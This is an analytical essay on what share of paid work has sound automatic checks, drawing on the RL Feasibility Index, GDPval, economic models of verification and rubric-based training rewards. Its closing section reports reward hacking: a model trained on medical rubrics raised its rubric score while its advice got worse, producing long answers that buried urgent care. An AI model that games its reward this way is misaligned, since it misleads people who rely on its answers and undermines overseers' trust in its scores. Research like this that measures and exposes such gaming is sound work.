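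The obvious way to pass this check is to copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If many traders relied on such systems, the price would no longer be an independent check on the systems' forecasts. Long-run questions also rarely have an active market, since few people want to lock up money for 20 years.

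The remaining option is to test a forecaster on questions that resolve soon and trust her on the ones that don't. With enough independent questions, the test bounds her error on questions of the same kind and horizon. Extending that bound to longer horizons is a guess, because the forces that matter over 20 years may have little effect over three months. A forecaster who chooses her own questions can also build a good record by picking easy ones. Half of ForecastBench's market questions, for example, are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

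Forecasters with a good record on other subjects may not do as well on AI progress. Alexander says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and the AI-assisted proof that Levent Alpöge released in November passed the Lean and Mathlib communities' checks. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and Alexander notes that some experts see no general problem. Even a long list of misses amounts to only a few independent tests, because the questions about AI progress all depend on the same few trends.

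## What share of paid work could be checked automatically?

Most people are paid for work such as processing insurance claims, teaching children, repairing lifts and running meetings, rather than for producing proofs, programs, experiments or forecasts. Nobody has measured what share of all paid work has a sound automatic check. The closest thing to a direct estimate is the RL Feasibility Index, which scores how easily developers could train an AI system to do a task by reinforcement learning (RL). Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built the index for 894 US occupations and revised it in September 2026.

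### How the index works

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do. It contains 18,797 task statements. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of instructions that people write for AI agents, kept the 17,951 statements with a valid importance rating, which excluded 26 occupations entirely. The index also covers 17,951 tasks.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored each task alongside the name of the occupation, because the same words can describe very different work in different occupations. For example, a statistical assistant prepares reports by formatting tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer has to weigh qualitative evidence and the views of many interested parties.

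The scoring has three stages:

1. The model decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task gets an index of 0. Of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores, 43.9% failed this "physical gate".
2. For each remaining task, the model identifies the main output and what would make it hard to verify.
3. The model gives the task eight scores from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each one.

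| Dimension | What a high score means | Average for tasks that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the output is right | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information exists in structured digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another | 4.4 |
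| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signs of success or failure come often and are specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | A program can do the work without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The task produces something that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

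The averages in the table have a mean of about 5.7, which gives an index of 52 and matches the mean index of 52.0 for the 10,045 tasks that passed the gate. Counting the physical tasks as zeros lowers the mean index to 29.2.

Verification has the second-lowest average score, after variability. A quarter of the digital tasks score 3 or less on verification, the median is 5, and at least a quarter score 7 or more.

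### Why the index is not a share of certifiable work

The index of 52.0 averages scores on eight dimensions, only one of which is verification, so it does not mean that 52% of digital work is checkable. A task that scored 10 on the other seven dimensions and 1 on verification would have an index of 87.5, while one that scored 1 on those seven and 10 on verification would have an index of 12.5.

The verification score is more relevant, but it also measures something weaker than soundness. The scale runs from tasks that only rare experts can judge, and on which even they disagree, to tasks that a program can settle completely. For scores in between, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told the model to give credit for written rubrics and AI judges, including methods that might plausibly exist within five years. A task could therefore score 7 because a language model will probably grade it fairly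 well. Their example of deterministic verification is code that compiles, but many incorrect programs also compile.

Setting physical work to zero makes sense for an index of training in software, but it doesn't show that physical work can't be checked automatically. A gauge can reject a badly machined part in a second, and a camera can spot an unfilled bottle. Both checks are automatic, though neither provides a certificate, since an instrument can be faulty.

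The 43.9% is also a share of task statements, not of hours or wages. An occupation has about 20 statements on average, and two occupations with the same number of statements count equally in the 43.9%, even if one employs a thousand times as many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts, for example, 2,030 mathematicians and 3.4 million registered nurses in the United States.

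Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the tasks within each occupation by importance, but this hardly changes the results (the weighted and unweighted averages have a correlation of 0.9995). Importance is a poor guide to how much time people spend on a task, and so is frequency. A five-minute task that someone does every working day takes about 21 hours a year, while a two-week task done once a quarter takes about 320 hours.

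### Do AI raters agree?

All the scores come from language models, and other studies have found such ratings unstable. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate identical tasks using the field's dominant rubric, which asks whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. The share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed to AI ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way.

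When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, the county-level result ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on which model had produced the scores. They also call the method circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach.

The RL Feasibility Index looks much more stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the correlations between models were 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for individual tasks. The models also agreed on the physical gate for about 94–95% of tasks. Averaging eight scores probably helps by smoothing out small differences that could flip a yes-or-no label.

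But much of this agreement comes from physical tasks, which fail the gate and score zero. If two models agreed on the gate as often as Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna did, but gave unrelated scores to the tasks that passed, the zeros alone would still produce a task-level correlation of about 0.74. Comparison with the older exposure rubric shows how large this effect can be. Across occupations, the two indices have a correlation of 0.912 when all tasks are included, but only 0.379 when the comparison is limited to tasks that pass the gate. With human exposure ratings in place of the model's, the correlation drops from 0.854 to −0.102. The two rubrics measure different things, so low agreement doesn't show that either is wrong, but a high correlation over all tasks is weak evidence of agreement on digital ones.

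Correlations also don't measure the overall level of the scores, which matters most for estimating a share. If one model added ten points to every score, its correlation with the others wouldn't change. GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average index of 59.6, compared with about 52 from the other two models.

The level of a model's ratings can depend on details that seem irrelevant. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far people could delegate tasks to AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was very consistent when it rated 100 tasks twice under identical instructions. But its average rating on a scale of 0 to 3 was 1.64 when the access software's default setting described it as a coding agent with tools, compared with 1.33 under neutral instructions. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used eight models and found only moderate agreement on absolute scores,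 with older models rating the same tasks as less exposed. Verification scores that give credit for AI judges may drift in the same way, since newer models may rate AI judges as more capable.

### How experts grade real work

Another approach is to test how well people and programs can judge finished work from real occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this with 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of all US wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the outputs include spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering drawings and customer-support messages.

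For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They saw the original request and its reference files, and each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the distance between them. Agreement between two experts who had graded the same work averaged 70.8%. Verdicts decided by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, but chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. If each expert independently picked the human's work 80% of the time, whatever its quality, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

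OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap reflects how often the experts disagreed with each other as well as how good the grader was. If each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and all errors are independent, two experts who agree 70.8% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time, and the grader would be right about 74% of the time. If the experts disagree because they want different things, there may be no right answer for a better grader to find.

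Both figures are far from soundness. The verdicts also only compare two pieces of work, and the better one can still contain a serious error. When other experts reviewed cases in which GPT-5's work had lost, they rated it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, about 3% of the time. In another 23% of ratings, they thought the model's work had been better.

These tasks should be easier to judge than most office work. Graders considered 89% of them well specified, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that relies on long conversations, private data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Newer models may well grade better than GPT-5 did, but they can't remove disagreement about what good work is.

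Expert checking also takes a lot of time. On average, the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, and its work won 39% of the time. If a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the average time is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. An instant check would raise this to about 1.6 times. Automatic checks become more valuable as models improve. If a model's work were always good enough, human review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times, while an instant check would allow the full 90.

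GDPval also shows why counting tasks can mislead. The median task takes 4 hours but the mean is 8.6, because a few are very long. The longest of the 1,320 tasks takes 605 hours, about 5% of the total, and accounts for 6% of the estimated labour cost. Models also won most often on tasks of less than two hours, so the share of tasks that AI does well will usually be larger than the share of hours those tasks take.

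### A bounding estimate

None of these sources separates sound checks from weaker ones, so any estimate of certifiable work rests partly on assumptions. The table starts with all US wages and keeps only part of them at each step. The last step keeps only wages for tasks that have a sound check on their whole output.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | 100% | 100% | 100% | US wages, about $10.8 trillion a year |
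| Share that is digital | 45% | 56% | 75% | Middle figure: tasks that pass the gate. Assumed: the range, and that wages divide roughly as tasks do |
| Share of digital work with some automatic check | 25% | 30% | 50% | The index's verification scores. Assumed: what score is high enough |
| Share of that work with a sound check | 5% | 15% | 30% | Assumed |
| **Result: some automatic check** | 11% | 17% | 38% | Product of the digital and automatic shares |
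| **Result: a sound check** | 0.6% | 2.5% | 11% | Product of all the shares |

The digital share of wages could be higher than 56%. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used online professional profiles to weight occupations by jobs, the index averaged at least 34 in every tenth of the pay range, compared with 29 when each occupation counted once. But these profiles probably leave out many manual workers. The share could also be lower if digital tasks take less time than physical tasks on the same list.

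The verification scores put bounds on the share of digital tasks that can be checked automatically. At least a quarter qualify if the required score is 7, and at most half qualify if it is 6. These checks include AI judges, so the 17% in the middle column is closer to the share of work that RL could use for training than to the share that anyone could certify.

The last assumption has the least evidence. The low figure of 5% applies if nearly all automatic checks are test suites, answer keys or model graders, as in most training data for mathematics and code. The high figure of 30% allows for a lot of clerical work that follows exact written rules.

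Official wage statistics provide a rough test of the result. Computer and mathematical occupations, where sound checks are most common, account for 3.4% of US jobs and 5.8% of wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* gives the same wage share for the previous year. The group also includes computer support specialists, who make up about one in six of its workers. Software and web developers, programmers and testers earn 2.8% of all wages.

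If a tenth of the whole group's work had a sound check and no other work did, the total would be 0.6%, the same as the low estimate. Reaching the high estimate of 11% would take a sound check on all of the group's work and nearly 6% of all other work, which is hard to believe because most software has no complete specification. A plausible assumption, more generous than the first, is that half of the group's work and 3% of all other work have a sound check, which gives 5.7%. A range of about 0.5% to 6% of wages is therefore easier to defend than the full range in the table.

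Even this may overstate how much certificates could help with AI, because some of the work in the range doesn't need AI. A program that recalculates everyone's pay from the hours and the rules is a sound check on a payroll clerk's arithmetic, but a company that has such a program doesn't need an AI system to do the sums. Certificates are most useful when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. For example, finding a hospital staff rota that satisfies every rule can be very difficult, but a program can quickly confirm that every ward has cover and that nobody works two shifts at once. The program can't check preferences that nobody wrote down, so the nurses may still dislike a rota that passes.

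The figure would be much higher if it included tasks where only part of the output has a sound check. For example, a program may be able to verify the totals in an accountant's report exactly, but not the judgement about whether a customer will ever pay. The estimate also leaves out the self-employed and most farm work, which the official wage data don't cover, and the share could differ in other countries because they have different mixes of jobs.

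The assumption about sound checks accounts for most of the width of the table's range. Its high figure is six times its low one, while for each of the other two assumptions the high figure is at most twice the low one. Researchers could replace this assumption with a measurement by drawing 200 digital tasks at random from O\*NET, trying to write a specification and a sound verifier for each, and having someone else try to get wrong answers accepted. If 5% of the tasks had a verifier that passed this test, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

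## Is the most valuable work the hardest to check?

If sound checks cover work that earns only a few per cent of wages, that share could include much of the most valuable work or only the least valuable. Several economists expect AI to make checkable work so cheap that most of the value will be in work that people still have to judge for themselves.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

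The fullest statement of this view comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, who give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as both grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

How long faults take to appear matters because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. A compiler reports an error almost at once, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. Experience reduces this burden because a good reviewer can often foresee how the work will turn out.

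A company automates a task if that costs less than a human wage, and it can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its checking budget. Together the two conditions produce four regimes, shown here with an illustrative task for each:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: translating a well-tested program | Runaway risk zone: advising on a ten-year company strategy |
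| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: mediating a family dispute |

Doubling computing power halves every cost to automate, which moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. The cost to verify falls more slowly and may rise. In the model, people gain experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it over time. If AI takes over two-thirds of the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually falls to a third of its old level and every check costs three times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with AI taking over junior workers' routine work, but it doesn't show that reviewers are getting worse.

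The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. But the share of tasks that companies could cheaply automate and people can't afford to check may be much larger. In this example, it is 20% if AI can cheaply do all the checkable tasks, but 50% if the two groups overlap as little as possible. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this share, rather than the gap, drives the risk.

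Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate their model. They assume wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power, and their charts use illustrative numbers, so the model can't be used to estimate the size of the gap or how fast it is growing. The direction of the result also follows largely from the assumption that one cost falls without limit while the other depends on human time. A formal proof doesn't fit that assumption, because a program checks it and faster computers lower the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues do treat proofs as easy to verify, but they also count any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test, as ordinary execution, so the work left for human judgement is hard to check by definition.

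### What a hundredfold fall in price does

The idea that value moves to the uncheckable part of work is a claim about bottlenecks. Suppose a product needs two inputs, checkable work and judgement, and each takes half the spending. If checkable work gets cheaper, whether value shifts to judgement depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch to an input when its relative price falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of checkable work leads producers to use about 0.5% more of it relative to judgement.

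If p is the price of checkable work, q is the price of judgement and σ is the elasticity, the standard formula for the cost of one unit of the product is

cost = (½p^(1−σ) + ½q^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)).

Both prices start at 1, so the cost is 1. With σ = 0.5, the exponents are ½ and 2. If AI cuts p to 0.01, the cost falls by about 70%, to (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1)² = 0.55² ≈ 0.30. Checkable work then accounts for 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of spending.

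| Elasticity | Share of spending on checkable work after the price fall | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% |

Above an elasticity of 1, the result reverses, because producers replace so much judgement with cheap checkable work that nearly all the spending goes to it. For example, a company might stop paying an expert to pick one promising design and instead have a program test ten thousand.

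Even at 0.5, "value" could mean several things. The whole 70% saving came from checkable work, but halving the price of that work again would now cut the total cost by only 5%, while halving the price of judgement would cut it by 46%. The next improvement is therefore worth most in judgement.

A larger share of spending also doesn't guarantee more money for the people who supply the judgement. Their share rises from 50% to 91%, but spending on judgement per unit of product falls from 0.50 to 0.275 because producers use less of it. If the price of judgement stays the same, total spending on it rises only if customers buy more than 1.8 times as much of the product.

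Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for checkable work and judgement. Catalini and colleagues set theirs to exactly 1 for convenience. In their model, human earnings shift to unmeasured work because AI competes with people for the measured kind, but unmeasured work's share of total income stays constant however cheap measured work becomes. *AI and Scale* (2026) calibrates a model for the automation of computer vision and finds that the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, and that labour's share of income falls at first and later recovers. Labour is not the same as uncheckable work, and computer vision is only one technology, but the result suggests that an economy can cross the threshold over time.

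The equal split also gives checkable work a larger share of costs than the wage estimates support. If work with a sound check accounts for 6% of costs, the top of the range that seemed defensible for wages, making it free at an elasticity of 0.5 cuts the total cost by only about 12% (1 − 0.94²). If work with any automatic check accounts for 17% of costs, the middle estimate for its share of wages, the saving is about 31%.

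### Does the hard part stay hard?

The arithmetic holds the list of checkable tasks fixed. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, let AI get better at every task as data about it accumulate. AI's productivity in a task is

productivity = f × (data)^η,

where η is between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the last. The factor f differs between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues mention easier verification as one reason why useful data may build up faster in some tasks than in others. Data come from doing the work, whether a person or a machine does it.

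If tasks can't easily replace one another, the economy has to keep producing the ones AI does badly. That work generates data that improve AI, and eventually AI takes over those tasks too. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the share of tasks done by people then falls towards zero, and that wages may rise for a time but eventually stagnate. The result holds when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η, which is 5 in their illustrations. So the low elasticity that makes judgement a valuable bottleneck also leads people to produce the data that let AI take it over.

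Automation can stop partway if the elasticity is above 1/η and tasks differ enough. The economy concentrates on a few tasks with plenty of data and never generates enough data about the rest to automate them. People keep doing the remaining tasks, and their wages grow without limit. But if data from each task help with every other task, directly or through a chain of related ones, full automation follows at any elasticity.

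In this model, full automation could take a very long time, and work that is hard to automate could stay valuable for generations. Without growth in the capital stock, the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks in proportion to time^(−η/(1−η)). With η = 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so the total elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the share to halve.

The conclusion that AI eventually learns everything depends on the assumption that more data keep improving it without limit. This is least plausible for work that nobody can check. Recordings of a thousand strategy meetings show what executives decided, but not which decisions were good, so a model trained on them might learn only to imitate an average executive. If the model's productivity levelled off there, the proof of full automation would no longer apply. Farboodi and colleagues treat poor verifiability as slowing learning, but for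 some tasks it may limit how much AI can learn.

### Paying for work that nobody can measure

Economists studied unmeasured work long before AI. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), considered an employee who divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one he can't. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

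One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose that on a fixed salary she spends 20 hours a week teaching tested material and 20 teaching children to think for themselves, and that the value of her work is proportional to the product of those hours, 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for test scores leads her to spend 30 hours on tested material and 10 on independent thinking. Scores go up, but the value of her work falls to 30 × 10 = 300.

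A fixed wage works because most people will do a reasonable job without being paid for each part of it. RLVR has no equivalent, since a model that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing. If developers reward only what a program can measure, they therefore face a stronger form of the teacher's problem.

This theory explains why employers often pay fixed salaries for work that combines measured and unmeasured tasks. It doesn't imply that unmeasured work is generally worth more, because an employer can ignore an unmeasured task that has little value.

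Buyers can't judge the quality of some services even after receiving them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence goods in 1973. A patient whose tooth stops hurting after a filling may never learn whether he needed it. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. More than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment.

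Poor checking can also lower the price of good work. Suppose a careful market report is worth $1,000 to a client and costs $700 to produce, while a careless one is worth $200 and costs $50. If half the reports are careless and clients can't tell them apart, they will pay at most $600, the average value of a report. Careful analysts then lose money on every report and leave the market, and the price falls to $200. Economists call this a lemons market, and Catalini and colleagues expect one for AI work if buyers can't distinguish checked output from unchecked. Nobody would produce careful reports, even though they would still be worth more than they cost. Valuable work can therefore go undone because it is hard to check, and wage data would not include it.

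### What the wage data show

The RL Feasibility Index gives a rough test of whether the most valuable work is the hardest to check, although verification is only one of the eight scores it averages. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the index with pay and seniority in about 94 million US positions. Feasibility peaks in the eighth wage decile and is higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, which is evidence against the idea that better-paid work is harder to check. The drop in the top two deciles gives the idea some support, and seniority adds a little more, since feasibility is highest in mid-level jobs and lowest for executives.

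Regressions on 888 occupations that control for seniority show no clear link between salary and scores on the 100-point index. An occupation with 2.7 times the mean salary of another at the same seniority scored 1.5 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher. When occupations were compared within the same broad group, the estimate was 3 points higher, which is also statistically insignificant. The first version of the index showed a clear positive link, of about 12 points across all occupations and 9 within groups. But that version used an older language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the tasks, so the link may have come more from how the model scored them than from the tasks themselves.

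Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also divided occupations by whether they scored above or below the median on their index and on the older measure of exposure to language models.

| Exposure to language models | RL feasibility | Positions (millions) | Mean salary | Managers or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 70.4 | $99,348 | 19.8% |
| High | Low | 5.1 | $122,970 | 44.2% |
| Low | High | 3.1 | $75,798 | 11.5% |
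| Low | Low | 15.0 | $61,610 | 4.5% |
| All | All | 93.7 | $93,783 | 18.4% |

The jobs in the second row, where a language model could save time but which would be hard to turn into training tasks, pay 31% more than average. This is limited evidence that the best-paid work is hard to check, because chief executives may account for the whole difference. They hold 45.8% of the positions in the row, or about 2.3 million, and if they earn more than about $157,500 on average, the other workers' average pay is below the overall average. The row also includes microbiologists, musicians and curators, partly because laboratory work and other physical tasks score zero on the index.

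Combining the rows gives the opposite impression. Positions in high-feasibility occupations pay about $98,400 on average, compared with about $77,200 in low-feasibility ones. Much of this difference comes from physical jobs, which pay less and score near zero whether or not anyone can check the work. A fairer test would compare digital jobs that differ only in how easy the work is to check, and neither comparison does that.

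Computer and mathematical occupations are a counterexample. They score highest of the broad groups in the revised index, and they pay about 70% more than average, according to official wage statistics. Programmers do plenty of work that tests can't check, but automatic checks haven't made programming low-paid. That could change as AI takes over more of the checkable work, and we can't tell from 2022 wages whether it will.

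### Why high pay is not the same as high value

A wage depends on how many others could do the job and how much of the work's benefit the employer can keep. The benefit to everyone else can be far larger. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators captured only about 2% of the total value of their innovations and that consumers received most of the rest. Executives' pay may also reflect their bargaining power. Even a strong link between pay and poor checkability would therefore be weak evidence of which work benefits society most.

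Some of the largest gains in history came from work whose results were easy to measure. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Plant breeders could weigh the grain from each test plot. Chip designers could measure speed, size and power use, and the price of computing has fallen by many orders of magnitude. These checks were measurements rather than certificates, and they took a season or a production run, but they let breeders and designers try many options and keep what worked.

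Such examples are easy to find partly because their results are easy to count. Nobody can say by what percentage better courts or wiser diplomacy improved the world in the same years. The measurable work also depended on judgement, since somebody had to decide that wheat was worth improving and that higher yields mattered more than qualities such as taste.

Markets can also encourage good work without certifying it. A surgeon or a law firm with a long record has a reputation to lose. Liability gives sellers a reason to check their work, because they have to pay for at least some failures. Suppose a company sells 1,000 AI-written contracts, and 10 contain errors that will cost clients $50,000 each. Lawyers could review all the contracts for $300,000 and catch eight of the errors, preventing $400,000 in losses. A company that has to compensate clients in full will pay for the review. If it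 expects to pay only half of the losses, the review saves it only $200,000, so it will skip the review even though that would prevent more in losses than it costs.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure results as AI makes the work cheap. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray quotes Catalini as expecting profits to go to firms that know what can go wrong and can insure against it. If they are right, some of the high pay for uncheckable work will be for taking responsibility when it fails, which a person or company can do without being any better at the work.

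Reputation and liability work only if somebody discovers the failure. They work fairly well for a bridge that collapses or a contract that a court rejects, and much less well for an unnecessary dental filling. They also weaken when the damage exceeds what the seller can pay, or appears only after the seller has gone out of business.

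## Can more work be made checkable?

The wage estimates describe the checks that exist now, but people keep building new ones. They write answer keys, set up test environments, split jobs into separate claims and turn experts' standards into checklists. If Wei's verifier's law is right, AI will get good at whatever becomes easy to check. But few of the new checks are sound, and some are expensive.

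### Preparing a check in advance

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls an answer key "privileged information", meaning nobody knows how to produce it from the problem and the proposed solution alone. Without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it.

In medicine, the answer key is usually a list of criteria for a good answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. If each criterion took five minutes to write, that is about 4,000 hours of work. ClinConsensus itself, a Chinese benchmark, has 75,000 criteria for 2,500 cases.

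Other preparation consists of building test environments. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes legal tasks that each give the agent an instruction and a file of documents about a client, and require it to produce a document. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares 22 models and uses two healthcare environments. In PhysicianBench, agents work on 100 cases in a simulated patient-record system and have to pass 670 checkpoints. In CHI-Bench, they handle 75 administrative cases, such as requests for an insurer's approval, and the best models completed 25.3% of attempts.

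Programs do part of the grading in both environments. They can confirm exactly whether the record shows that an agent ordered a particular test for a particular patient. This checks the treatment only if the case's author knew which test was right, and for a new patient nobody has written down the right test.

Prepared checks also need upkeep. The InclusionMed team collected 388 medical benchmarks, but only 104 came with enough material to rerun directly. The team reran eight and dropped three because models' scores were already close to the maximum.

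### Splitting a report into claims

Part of a job may have a sound check even if the whole job doesn't. Suppose an AI system writes a report on a company that a client may buy, and the report depends on 20 claims. Fifteen of them, such as totals and ownership shares calculated from agreed records, have certificates. The other five are judgements, for example that a court would enforce a certain clause. If each judgement is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole report is right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

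Without any certificates, 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be right have only a 36% chance of all being right. But the claims that are easiest to certify are often the ones that were most likely to be right anyway. If the 15 certifiable claims were each already 99% likely to be right and the five judgements 95%, certifying the 15 would raise the chance that the whole report is right only from 67% to 77%. To raise it to 95%, each of the five judgements would also have to be about 99% likely to be right.

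The figure of 0.77 also depends on the five judgements being independent. If they all rest on one assumption and are right or wrong together, the report is right with probability 0.95. If no two of them are ever wrong at once, the probability is 0.75.

Splitting work this way requires someone to write a specification for each claim that gets a certificate. It also doesn't check whether the list of claims is complete or whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, a report can contain 20 true claims and omit a lawsuit that would have changed the client's mind. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

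### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric grading splits up the standard instead of the work. Each yes-or-no criterion has a weight, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training then proceeds as in RLVR, with this fraction in place of a simple 1 or 0.

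*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts. A small model trained with these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. In the best version, the judge read the rubric but gave a single rating instead of adding up the criteria.

In a smaller experiment, training with AI-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9% if the AI had seen a reference answer when writing them and 32.0% if it hadn't. Training with physicians' rubrics led to 34.8%, and training with ratings against the reference answer, without a rubric, led to 31.7%. Most of the AI-written rubrics' advantage over direct rating therefore disappeared when the AI wrote them without a reference answer.

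Rubrics now cover a good deal of professional work. HealthBench Professional uses physicians' criteria to grade answers to 525 questions from clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, a version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. In *InclusionMed*, the ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 on patient communication, 55.5 on clinical decisions and 47.0 on medical calculation. Calculation is the easiest of the three to check exactly, so its low score is a reason not to treat the other two scores as measures of medical skill. Criteria for good communication may be easier to meet.

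Scores are lower when an answer has to meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a version of the legal benchmark with 120 private tasks. Its main score is the share of tasks on which a model meets the whole rubric. On another version, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best model passed 27.08% of tasks in November. Harvey, the legal AI company behind the benchmark, reports that further training of the model Kimi K3 nearly doubled the share of unseen tasks it completed, an increase of 9 percentage points. Much of the improvement was in detail and citations, which a rubric can capture fairly easily.

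### Meeting the criteria without the substance

Adding up criteria can reward the wrong answer. Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer says to get urgent medical care (weight 1.0).
- It explains how to take the baby's temperature (0.7).
- It mentions fluids (0.3).
- It mentions light clothing (0.3).

An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 43% (1.0/2.3), while one that omits it but meets the other three criteria scores 57%.

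*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in training. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

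The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless rewording changed the reward by about 1 point.

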